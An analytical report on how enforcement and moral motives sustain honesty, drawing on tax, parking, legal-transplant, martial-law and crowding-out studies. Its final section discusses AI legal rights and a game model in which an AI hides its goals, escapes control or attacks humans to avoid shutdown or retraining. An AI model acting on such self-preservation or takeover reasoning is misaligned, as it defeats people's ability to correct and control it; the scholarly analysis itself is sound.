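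Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) studied a Danish tax in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* The state does enforce this tax, but can check some kinds of income much more easily than others. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they pay people directly to the tax office, while taxpayers themselves report other income, such as the profits of a small business. The researchers worked with the tax authority to randomly select about half of a sample of more than 40,000 people for a thorough audit.

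Taxpayers failed to declare about 0.3 per cent of the income that somebody else had reported, but about 40 per cent of the income that nobody else had reported. The US Internal Revenue Service has estimated that about 1 per cent of wages with tax withheld goes undeclared, compared with about 55 per cent of income with little or no outside reporting.

Kleven and colleagues found that people with both self-reported income and income reported by others concentrated their evasion in the self-reported part. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to arise only because people who want to cheat become self-employed, though some may do so. The type of income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as sex, marital status or church membership. Audited people declared more self-reported income the following year, but the income that others reported for them hardly changed.

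Danes return lost wallets and trust their government more than most people do, so if intrinsic motives kept taxpayers honest anywhere, one would expect it in Denmark. In a tax audit experiment there, Kleven and colleagues found that most compliance depended on whether cheating was possible. Yet taxpayers declared about three fifths of the income that no third party reported. Fear of an audit explains some of this honesty and conscience presumably explains some, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

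The system also moves the problem from the taxpayer to her employer. The two could agree to report a lower wage and share the tax they saved. Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez (2016) argue that this is difficult in a large firm, which needs accurate records to run its business and has many employees who might report the fraud, out of spite or for a reward. It is easier in a small business, such as a restaurant with two waiters, because fewer people could report it. Employer reporting is one of the better examples of a rule that selfish people can sustain, though the tax office still has to act on the information it receives.

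### Diplomats in New York

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking tickets in New York because immunity protected them from any penalty. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) used this to compare how people from many countries parked in the same city when none of them could be punished. Over five years, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. Kuwait's diplomats averaged about 250 unpaid tickets each per year, while diplomats from Norway, Sweden and Japan had none.

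Diplomats in New York from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt generally had more unpaid parking tickets. Fisman and Miguel take this as evidence that people bring the norms of their home country with them. After the city gained the power to take away the special number plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets, unpaid tickets fell by almost 98 per cent, and most of the large differences between countries disappeared.

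Discipline from home may explain some of the Norwegians' restraint. A diplomat whose ministry would reprimand him for an unpaid ticket still faces enforcement, even if New York can't punish him. Colombia and Azerbaijan also had no unpaid tickets, though surveys rated both as fairly corrupt, which suggests that some missions had strict rules of their own. Some of the fall in unpaid tickets after 2002 may also have come from diplomats paying their fines without changing where they parked.

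Still, supervision alone can't easily explain why dozens of missions got no tickets in five years, since foreign ministries have more important things to do. More likely, many diplomats would not have parked in front of a fire hydrant even if nobody could fine them. A city whose drivers were all like them would need very few traffic wardens. But New York couldn't choose its diplomats, and the threat of losing their number plates worked on all of them.

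### Borrowed laws

If incentives were all that mattered, a country could copy another's legal code and courts and expect roughly the same results. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard (2003) tested something close to this in 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. They separated countries that developed their own legal systems from those that received one from abroad. They called a recipient receptive if it adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as settlers from the country of origin would. Japan, which studied French and German codes at length before writing its own, counted as receptive.

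The measure of success was "legality", an index that combined ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that a government would break contracts or seize property. Unreceptive countries scored clearly lower than countries that had developed or adapted their law. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law came from England, France, Germany or Scandinavia. Berkowitz and colleagues argue that people must understand a law and want to use it before they will demand good courts, and that without this demand lawyers and judges have little reason to improve the law.

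But many of the unreceptive countries had been colonies, where the foreign power had built courts to protect its own officials and merchants, and many were poor when they received the law. Poverty and extractive government could explain both the lack of adaptation and the weak courts. The researchers also already knew the countries' later history when they judged which ones had been receptive.

Afghanistan is a more recent and much more expensive example. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, who audited American spending there, published *What We Need to Learn* in August 2021, the month the Taliban took Kabul. By then the United States had spent about $145 billion over twenty years rebuilding the country's army, police, courts and economy. The inspector general criticised American officials for imposing formal rule of law on a country where people settled 80 to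 90 per cent of disputes informally. Afghanistan had courts with laws and salaried judges, but many Afghans did not regard them as the proper place to settle a land dispute.

The same review contains plenty of evidence for a simpler explanation, that the court system was built in conditions where it might have failed even if everybody in the country had respected judges. American agencies set unrealistic deadlines and spent money faster than anyone could supervise it. Staff left after a year or less, taking what they had learned with them. Some American police advisers had watched television dramas to learn about policing. The war continued throughout.

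Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews (2013) developed this reply in *Looking Like a State*. They argue that donors reward governments for copying the appearance of successful institutions, such as an anti-corruption agency with the right statutes, whether or not the copies work. They also describe how such an institution can fail if it has to do too much too early. A new customs office that collects high duties from rich importers exposes its badly paid officers to large bribes before it can catch those who take them. Once most officers take bribes, recovery is hard. In their account, weak supervision and strong temptation are enough to cause this failure, which the wage condition in the economists' models would also predict.

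Some institutions have improved faster than one would expect a country's norms to change, which is one reason to take the reply seriously. In 2004, Georgia dismissed its entire traffic police, about 16,000 officers notorious for demanding bribes. It hired a much smaller force at several times the old pay and sent undercover officers to test them. Within a few years, hardly any drivers surveyed reported paying a bribe. The rapid-response squad in Ceará followed a similar plan. Mancha and colleagues attribute its success to keeping its recruitment, incentives and oversight separate from those of the dysfunctional police force that created it.

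Neither case proves that norms are unimportant. Both governments hired new people as well as changing the incentives, and recruits who have never worked in a corrupt station bring different habits and ideas of what colleagues expect. Georgia's reformers had also just won power in a popular uprising against corruption. The reforms are still evidence against the stronger claim that an institution can't be better than the norms of the society around it.

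In Afghanistan, many people who avoided the government's courts took their disputes to the Taliban's, which were quicker, demanded fewer bribes and enforced their decisions. These people evidently wanted someone to apply rules to their disputes. The Taliban's judges used religious law that villagers recognised, which fits the argument about norms, but they also had armed men to carry out their judgments, which fits the argument about capacity. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to compare otherwise similar villages, some with courts that applied familiar law but had no power to enforce it, and others with courts that had ample power but applied foreign law.

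### Seoul, 3 December 2024

The earlier cases mostly concern ordinary people and the officials who supervise them. Any constitution has a harder problem when the head of government tells soldiers and police to break it.

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and the army banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution required the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 Assembly members demanded it. Police blocked the gates of the Assembly, and special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Members climbed the fence, while citizens gathered outside and staff blocked the corridors with furniture. At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon announced three and a half hours later that he would lift it.

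On 4 April 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. It found that he had told the commander of the special forces to break down the doors and drag lawmakers out before enough of them could assemble to vote. Yoon's lawyers had argued that the affair was brief and did little harm. The court did not count the plan's failure in his favour, replying that parliament could act so quickly only because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

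The court's explanation is consistent with both accounts, because the participants had different reasons to resist. Most of the 190 legislators belonged to opposition parties, and Yoon had ordered the security services to track several of their leaders. They were defending their own positions as well as their office, which is the motive Madison relied on. Eighteen members of Yoon's own party also voted against him, at some risk to their careers. The citizens outside had the least selfish reason to be there, since one more person at the gate would hardly change the result and nobody knew whether the soldiers would shoot.

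The soldiers matter most, since they could have cleared the chamber. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded troops from the capital's defence force, told the court that his superior had ordered him to bring members out. He said he had asked the commander to reconsider, and had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge over the river to the Assembly. Soldiers who held back may have acted from conscience, or from fear of punishment, because Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for the army's seizure of power in 1979 and 1980. An officer who expected the vote to succeed also had to expect a trial. The crowd and the live broadcasts made the vote look more likely to succeed, and each soldier who hesitated gave the others another reason to hesitate. Basu thinks law works this way among self-interested officials.

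South Korea's constitution in May 1980 also required the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly demanded it. The generals who controlled the country extended martial law a few days before the Assembly was due to meet and sent troops to keep its members out. Soldiers obeyed, and went on to kill many civilians in Gwangju. The written remedy was nearly the same in both years, but it had no effect in 1980.

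More than soldiers' attitudes had changed between 1980 and 2024. The generals of 1980 had spent months placing allies in important commands, while many of the officers in 2024 learned of the plan that evening. By 2024, the country also had free elections, a Constitutional Court and the example of the 1996 convictions. These changes can accurately be described as better incentives or as nearly forty years of practice in democratic norms. But the comparison does show that the clause in the constitution was not enough by itself.

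### Which conduct needs enforcement

The evidence for the institutional account is strongest where a dishonest act is profitable and easy to hide. Theft, robbery and undeclared income grew, or were already common, where the chance of punishment was small, including in countries with a reputation for honesty. Most of the crime figures fit Byrnes's estimate of human nature and a more pessimistic one equally well. The tax studies are harder to reconcile with his estimate, because they suggest that a large share of ordinary people cheat when no third party reports their income.

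The motivational account works better for conduct that other people can see and for the work of enforcement. Copenhagen's drivers followed the traffic rules because passers-by objected when they didn't, and Trolle's volunteers came forward when the resistance approved. Parliament survived the night in Seoul partly because people with little to gain stood at a gate.

The two accounts have not faced equally severe tests. Police strikes and unenforced taxes remove punishment but leave people's motives roughly unchanged, so they show how well people follow norms without enforcement. Testing Kant's claim that even a nation of devils could form a working state would require keeping a state's laws, courts and police while removing the wish to follow norms from the people who run them. No country has met those conditions. Afghanistan is the closest case here, but Afghan officials had norms and loyalties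 of their own, and the institutions they were supposed to run were badly built.

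## How incentives and motives change each other

Comparing a city with and without police reveals people's motives only if losing the police does not change those motives. Much of economics similarly assumes that moral motives and incentives have separate effects that add up. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, calls this assumption separability and argues that it is often false.

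Suppose a tax clerk refuses a bribe of 1,000 only if the expected penalty plus the value she places on her own honesty is at least 1,000. Her honesty is worth 600 to her and the expected penalty is 200, so she accepts. If the office raises the expected penalty to 500 through closer supervision and nothing else changes, the total becomes 1,100 and she refuses. But she may resent the supervision so much that honesty is now worth only 300 to her. The total is then 800 again, so she still accepts the bribe and the office has wasted its money. If the value she places on honesty falls below 300, she will accept some smaller bribes that she would have refused before.

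Fines, payments and close supervision can weaken people's prosocial motivation, an effect economists call crowding out. Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and concluded that incentives occasionally strengthened moral motives but more often weakened them. If crowding out cancels only part of a penalty's effect, an office that has to reach a fixed standard of honesty may need a larger penalty than it would without crowding out, so crowding out isn't always a reason to use weaker incentives.

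### What people infer from a penalty

People can often guess from an incentive what the person who chose it wants and what he thinks of them. Bowles describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003) in which an investor gave money to a trustee, who could return some of it. The investor said how much he wanted back, and in one version he could also threaten a fine if he got less. Trustees returned the most when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and the least when he did threaten one. One third of the investors who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50 per cent more than the others.

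The trustees seem to have objected to greed more than to fines. Threatening a fine reduced the amount they returned by only 8 per cent when the investor asked for an equal split, but by 38 per cent when he asked for most of the gains.

Supervision can also offend people who like to decide for themselves. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) let an employer either set a minimum level of output or leave the choice to the worker, who paid the cost of production. Workers produced less when the employer set a minimum. With the lowest minimum, employers who imposed it earned on average half as much as those who didn't. Most workers saw the minimum as a sign of distrust, and the employers who imposed it did expect less of them. It is therefore hard to separate a dislike of control from a dislike of being distrusted in this experiment.

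Anton Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated this experiment with 476 students, and their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Control still reduced goodwill, but usually not by enough to make control self-defeating.

Bowles describes a well-known case from outside the laboratory, in Boston's fire department. In 2001 the fire commissioner noticed that firefighters often called in sick on Mondays and Fridays. He replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432.

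Bowles suggests that the new system insulted the firefighters, and that some of them gave up an ethic of working even when they felt unwell. A simpler explanation is that firefighters decided they were entitled to 15 days, much as employees are entitled to holidays. Halikias says in *The Trouble with Incentives*, a review of Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy*, that virtually everyone took close to the maximum number of days. The figures come from newspaper reports about one department, with no comparison group, so they can't show which explanation is right. Bowles expects that a heavier penalty would have ended the abuse, though he doubts that penalties could produce a firefighter's bravery.

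Organisations may keep using incentives that do harm overall, so the continued use of a penalty doesn't prove that it makes the organisation as a whole work better. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter that Bowles cites, employers and workers together earned less when employers could fine workers for low effort. Yet employers who offered the contracts that economic theory recommends more than doubled their profits, because they saved more on wages than they lost from lower effort. The workers earned less than half as much as before.

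### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. Six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for parents who came at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

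The six centres that introduced the fine averaged about 8 late arrivals per centre each week beforehand, about 16 during the twelve weeks of the fine, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after they abolished it. In the other four centres, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

The usual explanation is that parents had thought of the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that this doesn't explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, so they add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

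Their other explanation does not require moral motives. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so a selfish parent might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling his child. The fine suggested that the manager would do nothing worse than charge 10 shekels. Parents gradually tested this, found it was true, and still knew it after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either explanation. If this one is correct, a fine can backfire even among Kant's devils, and the study is not evidence of crowding out.

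A related experiment by the same researchers supports the idea that a small payment can change how people see a task. They asked students to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than students who were told nothing about such payments.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, asked people in online surveys how they would behave in the day-care situation. In their initial results, the fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and people's moral view of lateness did not shift as the usual explanation requires. This is only weak evidence against the original finding, since people may not foresee how a fine would affect them and had no real teacher to inconvenience. But the original finding comes from ten day-care centres, which is also a small basis for a general theory.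 Kranton (2019), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, a sympathetic essay on Bowles's work, says the mechanism behind such results remains largely hidden and argues that economists need to study local norms and institutions before they can predict what an incentive will do.

### Incentives that strengthen motives

In 2002, Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by 94 per cent. Bowles thinks the tax worked so well because carrying a plastic bag became as embarrassing as wearing a fur coat. Some of the fall may be because cloth bags are a cheap substitute. Still, shoppers clearly did not treat the tax as permission to use as many bags as they could afford, though the usual explanation of the Haifa result might suggest they would.

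Punishing other people can also make someone more cooperative. Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi (2007) assured students at Hokkaido University in Japan that anyone who didn't contribute to a common project would be punished. According to Bowles, the students then contributed more, even though the assurance did not change their own incentives. They apparently wanted to cooperate but were afraid of being exploited. Auditing their neighbours gives such conditional cooperators a reason to pay their own taxes willingly.

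The effect of a penalty also depends on who imposes it. An employer who fines a worker usually profits from the fine, whereas the punishers in Fehr and Gächter's anonymous groups gained nothing. Bowles suggests that free riders in those groups gave more because they felt ashamed, while people who think a punishment is unfair get angry and give less. People may therefore obey courts and tax offices more willingly if officials do not profit from the fines.

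Payments for blood were once the standard example of crowding out. Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying donors makes people less willing to give. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of gift cards, time off work and similar rewards, and found that almost all of them increased donations. Crowding out can happen, but people designing incentives can't assume it will.

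### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

Partial enforcement may be worse for honesty than almost none, according to Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*. In their game, a buyer decides whether to make a deal with a seller. If she stays out, each gets 50 cents. If they make a deal and the seller keeps it, each gets $1.50. If he cheats, a court may hold him liable, in which case she still gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20 after legal costs. If the court fails to act, he gets $2.50 and she gets 20 cents. The average payoffs when the seller cheats depend on how reliable the court is:

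| Chance that the court acts | Seller who cheats | Buyer he cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

When the court acts 90 per cent of the time, a selfish seller keeps the deal because he would get $1.50 for honesty and only $1.33 for cheating. At 10 per cent, he would cheat if offered a deal, but a buyer who knows he is selfish will stay out, since she gets 50 cents by staying out and could expect only 33 from dealing with him. Only honest sellers get deals, so honesty is profitable. At 50 per cent, buyers make deals even with known cheats, because they can expect 85 cents instead of the 50 they get by staying out. Cheats then earn more than honest sellers. Bohnet and colleagues assume that people gradually adopt the attitudes that earn the most, so in the long run honesty spreads where enforcement is weak and disappears where it is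 moderate.

The argument works only if buyers can recognise honest sellers. Bohnet and colleagues show in an appendix that if buyers' impressions are unreliable enough, cheats do better even when enforcement is weak. A village where everybody knows everybody may therefore manage well with little enforcement, but a city of strangers may not.

Bohnet and colleagues tested the model on 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard, mostly in anonymous pairs that changed every round. For three rounds, different groups played with different levels of enforcement. At Harvard, sellers honoured 61 per cent of deals when the court acted 10 per cent of the time and 43 per cent when it acted half the time, as the model suggests. At Berkeley, they honoured one deal in eight at the lowest level, 21 per cent at the middle level and 86 per cent at the highest. These early rounds are therefore mixed evidence for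 the model's prediction that honesty is lowest at the middle level of enforcement, though that prediction is about the long run.

The later rounds fit the model better. In these rounds all groups played with the weakest enforcement, and the share of deals that sellers honoured in the changing pairs rose from 41 per cent in the fourth round to 77 per cent in the ninth and last. Of 69 sellers, 33 cheated at first and then became honest for good. Keeping buyers in the game can't have been their only motive, because it gave them no reason to be honest in the last round. But buyers couldn't tell which sellers were honest, so honesty can't have spread by earning more, which is how it spreads in the model. The experiment therefore shows that honesty can grow under weak enforcement, but not that it grows for the reason the model gives.

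### Laws that conflict with norms

A stricter law can also weaken its own enforcement. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model a law as a limit on some behaviour, such as accepting gifts. Each person works with a randomly chosen partner and does better if the two behave alike. Someone who obeys the law therefore has a selfish reason to report a partner who breaks it, because the authorities will then force the partner to behave more similarly. Someone who breaks the law doesn't report a partner, because an investigation would expose both of them.

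Suppose a tax office bans gifts worth more than 50, and a tenth of its officials break the rule. Those officials won't report anyone else, because they have something to hide. An official offered a gift of 500 therefore has a 90 per cent chance of working with somebody who would report him. If he would lose 700 as a result, the expected penalty is 630 and he refuses. The office then bans all gifts, including the chocolates that half the staff accept from taxpayers and don't intend to give up. Now half of his possible partners have something to hide, so the expected penalty falls to 350 and he accepts the gift.

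Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that a law far from prevailing behaviour can backfire, and that governments may do better to tighten laws gradually. If the office first bans gifts above 30, most staff may comply and remain willing to report those who don't. This changes what their colleagues expect and makes a limit of 10 easier to enforce later. Higher fines also have mixed effects in the model, because people who obey the law become more careful while those who still break it go further.

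France's long campaign against duelling shows how a social norm can undermine a law. Kings repeatedly banned duelling and sometimes executed duellists, but noblemen continued to fight because their peers despised anyone who refused a challenge. Witnesses were usually the duellists' friends and had often fought duels themselves, so few would inform the authorities.

The people in this model have no moral motives. They follow the norm because behaving as others do is convenient, yet the law still depends on that norm to get people to report lawbreakers. The transplanted laws that people never used may have failed partly because they lacked the support of such a norm, whatever those people thought about right and wrong.

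### Honesty over generations

The effects of an incentive can outlast it. In an experiment by Josef Falkinger and colleagues (2000), an incentive scheme greatly increased contributions to a common project. Bowles reports that when the participants later took part without the scheme, they contributed 26 per cent less than people who had never experienced it. But experiments last at most a few hours, and Bowles compares acquiring new preferences to acquiring an accent, which takes years.

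In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) looked for longer-term effects. They asked 2,568 young people in 23 countries to roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. They paid participants one unit of money per point reported, but nothing for a six. Honest people would earn 2.5 units on average, and people who claimed the maximum would earn 5.

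Participants in countries with less corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud claimed about 3.2 units on average, compared with about 3.5 elsewhere. Few people in any country lied as much as they could. Many seem to have reported whichever of their two rolls paid more, which would yield about 3.5 units on average and may have felt less like lying. Gächter and Schulz measured national rule-breaking in 2003, when most participants were children, so they could hardly have caused it. This supports the idea that people grow up less honest where rule-breaking is common. But a comparison of 23 countries can't rule out that something else, such as poverty or family ties, affects both.

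Good institutions may also weaken private honesty. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017), Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn and colleagues studied the Kuba Kingdom, founded in the early seventeenth century in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The kingdom had courts with juries, a police force, taxes and an unwritten constitution that divided power, while nearby peoples with similar origins lived in villages and small chiefdoms. The researchers gave descendants of each group tasks in which they could cheat for money unseen. Descendants of the kingdom's subjects followed the rules less and cheated more than descendants of its neighbors.

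Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put less effort into teaching children to follow rules when the state will enforce them anyway. In line with this, Kuba parents considered such teaching less important than other parents did. The kingdom's subjects may also have learned to evade a state that taxed them heavily, or colonial rule may have affected the two groups differently. If the first explanation is right, the damage would become visible only after the state weakened.

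Sascha Becker, Katrin Boeckh and colleagues (2016) found more encouraging results in eastern Europe. They compared people living on either side of the former border of the Habsburg Empire, which had a reputation for competent and fairly honest officials. People on the Habsburg side trusted courts and police more and paid fewer bribes, though the empire had collapsed in 1918. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings about the Kuba, because the two studies measured different things. A strong state may leave people with more trust in officials and fewer scruples when nobody is looking.

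Bowles and other researchers studied 15 small societies of hunters, herders and farmers and found that people with more experience of markets made more generous offers to strangers. One would expect the opposite if incentives generally destroyed moral motives. Halikias notes that rich market societies also have relatively high trust. Bowles attributes this partly to the rule of law, which protects people who behave well from those who would exploit them. Halikias finds this explanation incomplete because it neglects other influences on trust, such as inequality, ethnic diversity and voluntary associations.

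### How a panel multiplies honesty

A simple calculation made for this report shows how far institutional checks can make up for weak motives. Suppose a panel of three officials decides cases by majority vote. Each official is corrupt with probability q, independently of the others, and corrupt officials always work together. The panel fails if at least two are corrupt. The chance that exactly two are corrupt is 3q²(1 − q), and the chance that all three are is q³, so the panel fails with probability 3q² − 2q³.

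| Chance that one official is corrupt | Chance that the panel fails |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 |

The panel is more reliable than a single official only if most officials are already honest. If one official in a hundred is corrupt, the panel is over thirty times as reliable. If half are corrupt, it makes no difference, and if 70 per cent are, a single official would be safer.

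The benefit also depends on the members acting independently. If all three always act alike, as copies of one AI model might, the panel fails with probability q, just like a single official. Even a little dependence matters. If one panel in ten consists of three friends who always act alike, and q is 0.01, the overall chance of failure rises from about 0.0003 to 0.0013.

Serving on a panel might make an official less scrupulous, because she resents sharing her decisions or relies on the others to be careful. By the same formula, a panel whose members are each corrupt with probability 0.059 fails about as often as a single official who is corrupt with probability 0.01. Serving on the panel would therefore, on this rough estimate, have to make officials nearly six times as likely to be corrupt before the panel did worse than a single official. That is a far larger effect than the experiments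 on distrust would suggest, so crowding out is a stronger argument against petty fines and insulting supervision than against dividing power.

### When one can replace the other

Strong enforcement can replace honesty in the people it applies to. In Bohnet and colleagues' game, a court that acts 90 per cent of the time makes selfish and honest sellers behave alike. Employers' reports to the Danish tax office have nearly the same effect on wage earners. Honesty can also replace enforcement when people know one another well enough to avoid cheats, as the game suggests happens when courts are weak.

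Between these extremes, incentives and motives often need each other. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) varied contract enforcement and employers' trust in a laboratory market where employers offered wages and workers then chose how hard to work. To make some employers more trusting, they showed them examples of workers who had behaved well in earlier sessions. They showed other employers examples of workers who had behaved badly.

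When employers could break their promises about wages, trust made no difference to how much the two sides produced together. Employers paid what they had promised in only 11 to 13 per cent of deals, so even workers who would have repaid generosity had no reason to work hard. When the rules bound employers to their promises, trust helped at first, but the benefit faded as employers learned that high wages were unprofitable on average. Trust had a large and lasting effect only when employers could also track each worker's performance. Trusting employers then offered good wages, discovered which workers responded, and kept rewarding them. Distrustful employers didn't discover that this would have worked because they never offered good wages in the first place.

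In these markets, better enforcement did little when employers were distrustful, and more trust did little when promises were worthless. A government may therefore see few results if it reforms its courts while everyone still expects to be cheated, or if it campaigns for honesty while its courts don't work. In another version of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues let employers see all the workers' records, which made up for low trust. Employers could rely on those records because the experimenters kept them honestly. In a tax office or a court, officials keep the records, and if most officials are corrupt, adding more of them to check the records will not make the records reliable.

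## Whether law could bind AI systems that do not care about norms

Byrnes expects institutions to face the problem of the mostly corrupt office as they come to rely on AI systems that can plan and act for themselves at least as well as skilled people. He thinks such systems will have their own goals and no intrinsic motivation to follow norms. Other writers accept that this could happen but are more hopeful about the result. They point out that people with conflicting goals already live together under shared laws, and that AI systems might do the same.

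### Law instead of shared values

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly accepted very capable robots but thought they must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that someone who had to move to another country would want neighbours who paid for her skills, sold her good things cheaply and didn't rob her, rather than neighbours who were sickly or gave the right answers to a survey about values.

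Hanson compared people living among far more capable robots to someone retiring to another country. A retiree has little work to offer the inhabitants, so she depends on them to respect her savings. Hanson argued that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people's property, people could live well on their investments in a world they barely understood. He conceded that values would still matter somewhat, since robots might vote to change the law or be unhappy enough to revolt.

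The comparison assumes much of what Byrnes disputes. A pensioner who moves to Portugal is safe partly because most Portuguese bank clerks and police officers would be ashamed to rob an old woman. Her safety doesn't show that the law would protect her if they felt no shame.

Matthew Barnett made a more detailed proposal in 2024, which would let AI systems own property, make contracts and go to court, while keeping some controls on them. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to appear before any of them could overpower humanity. Because people could modify such a system or switch it off at any time, it would have good reason to hide its goals and try to escape. Stricter control would give it more reason to deceive, which would lead to even stricter control. Legal rights would let it pursue its goals openly. Barnett thinks the policy would do little harm if AI systems turned out to share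 human goals, because they could give their earnings to the people they cared about.

### Why the default is a trap

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for such rights by modelling humans and AIs as the two players in a game. Barnett drew on an earlier version of the article, which already contained many of his arguments. The game concerns moderately powerful AI systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run serious risks in an open conflict. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If it shares 40 per cent of his goals and he could replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, he will want to, and the police and courts will support him. The AI can't achieve its goals if he switches it off, so it has reason to resist him and anyone who might take his side.

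Each player can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently removing people's power to interfere. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

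Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000. Legal penalties don't deter the AI, because it already expects people to destroy it and a court has nothing more to take away.

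A law against deleting AI systems might help a little. Suppose it leads people to exploit an AI instead of destroying it, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. But this works only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. People would also be tempted to repeal the law, since everything it gives the AI comes at their expense, and an AI that expected repeal might attack first.

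Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest deal and 1 if they don't trade. Without a court, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so selfish people won't deal. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, breaking the deal leaves each side with 2, so both prefer to keep it.

People and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They could, however, make many small contracts that a court could enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that a long series of such deals would eventually be worth more than a single attack. At 3 per deal, each side passes 5,000 after 1,667 deals, and the game becomes:

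| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

For contracts to be worth anything, AIs would also need to own what they earned and be able to sue anyone who damaged it. Corporations already have these rights, although they too are not human and their goals differ from people's.

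### How much trade is enough

The figure of 1,667 deals makes peace look easier to maintain than it is, because the model gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would presumably keep its earnings, so an AI that had traded honestly 1,667 times could still gain 5,000 more by attacking. Peace is safe only if future trade is always worth more than an attack.

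Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals. But if the AI discounts the future heavily enough, no number of deals will keep it from attacking. By the usual formula for repeated games, 3 per deal for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of the next deal relative to the current one. This reaches 5,000 only when δ is 0.9994. If the two sides make one deal a day, the AI must value a deal a year from now at least about 80 per cent as much as a deal today. With one deal a month, the figure is over 99 per cent. The discount includes the risk that trade will end, so an AI that saw a one-in-four chance each year of people becoming useless to it would attack even with daily deals.

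Even when trade is worth more than an attack, both sides may attack, because each does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI if humans also trade and nothing if they attack, while attacking is worth 5,000 if humans trade and 1,000 if they attack. If p is the chance that humans trade, trading is worth 6,000p on average and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so the AI trades only if p is at least one half. If lasting trade were worth 14,000, a one-in-ten chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AI systems rights early, while people could still profit from forcing them to work. Giving up that profit would be a believable sign that people meant to keep trading.

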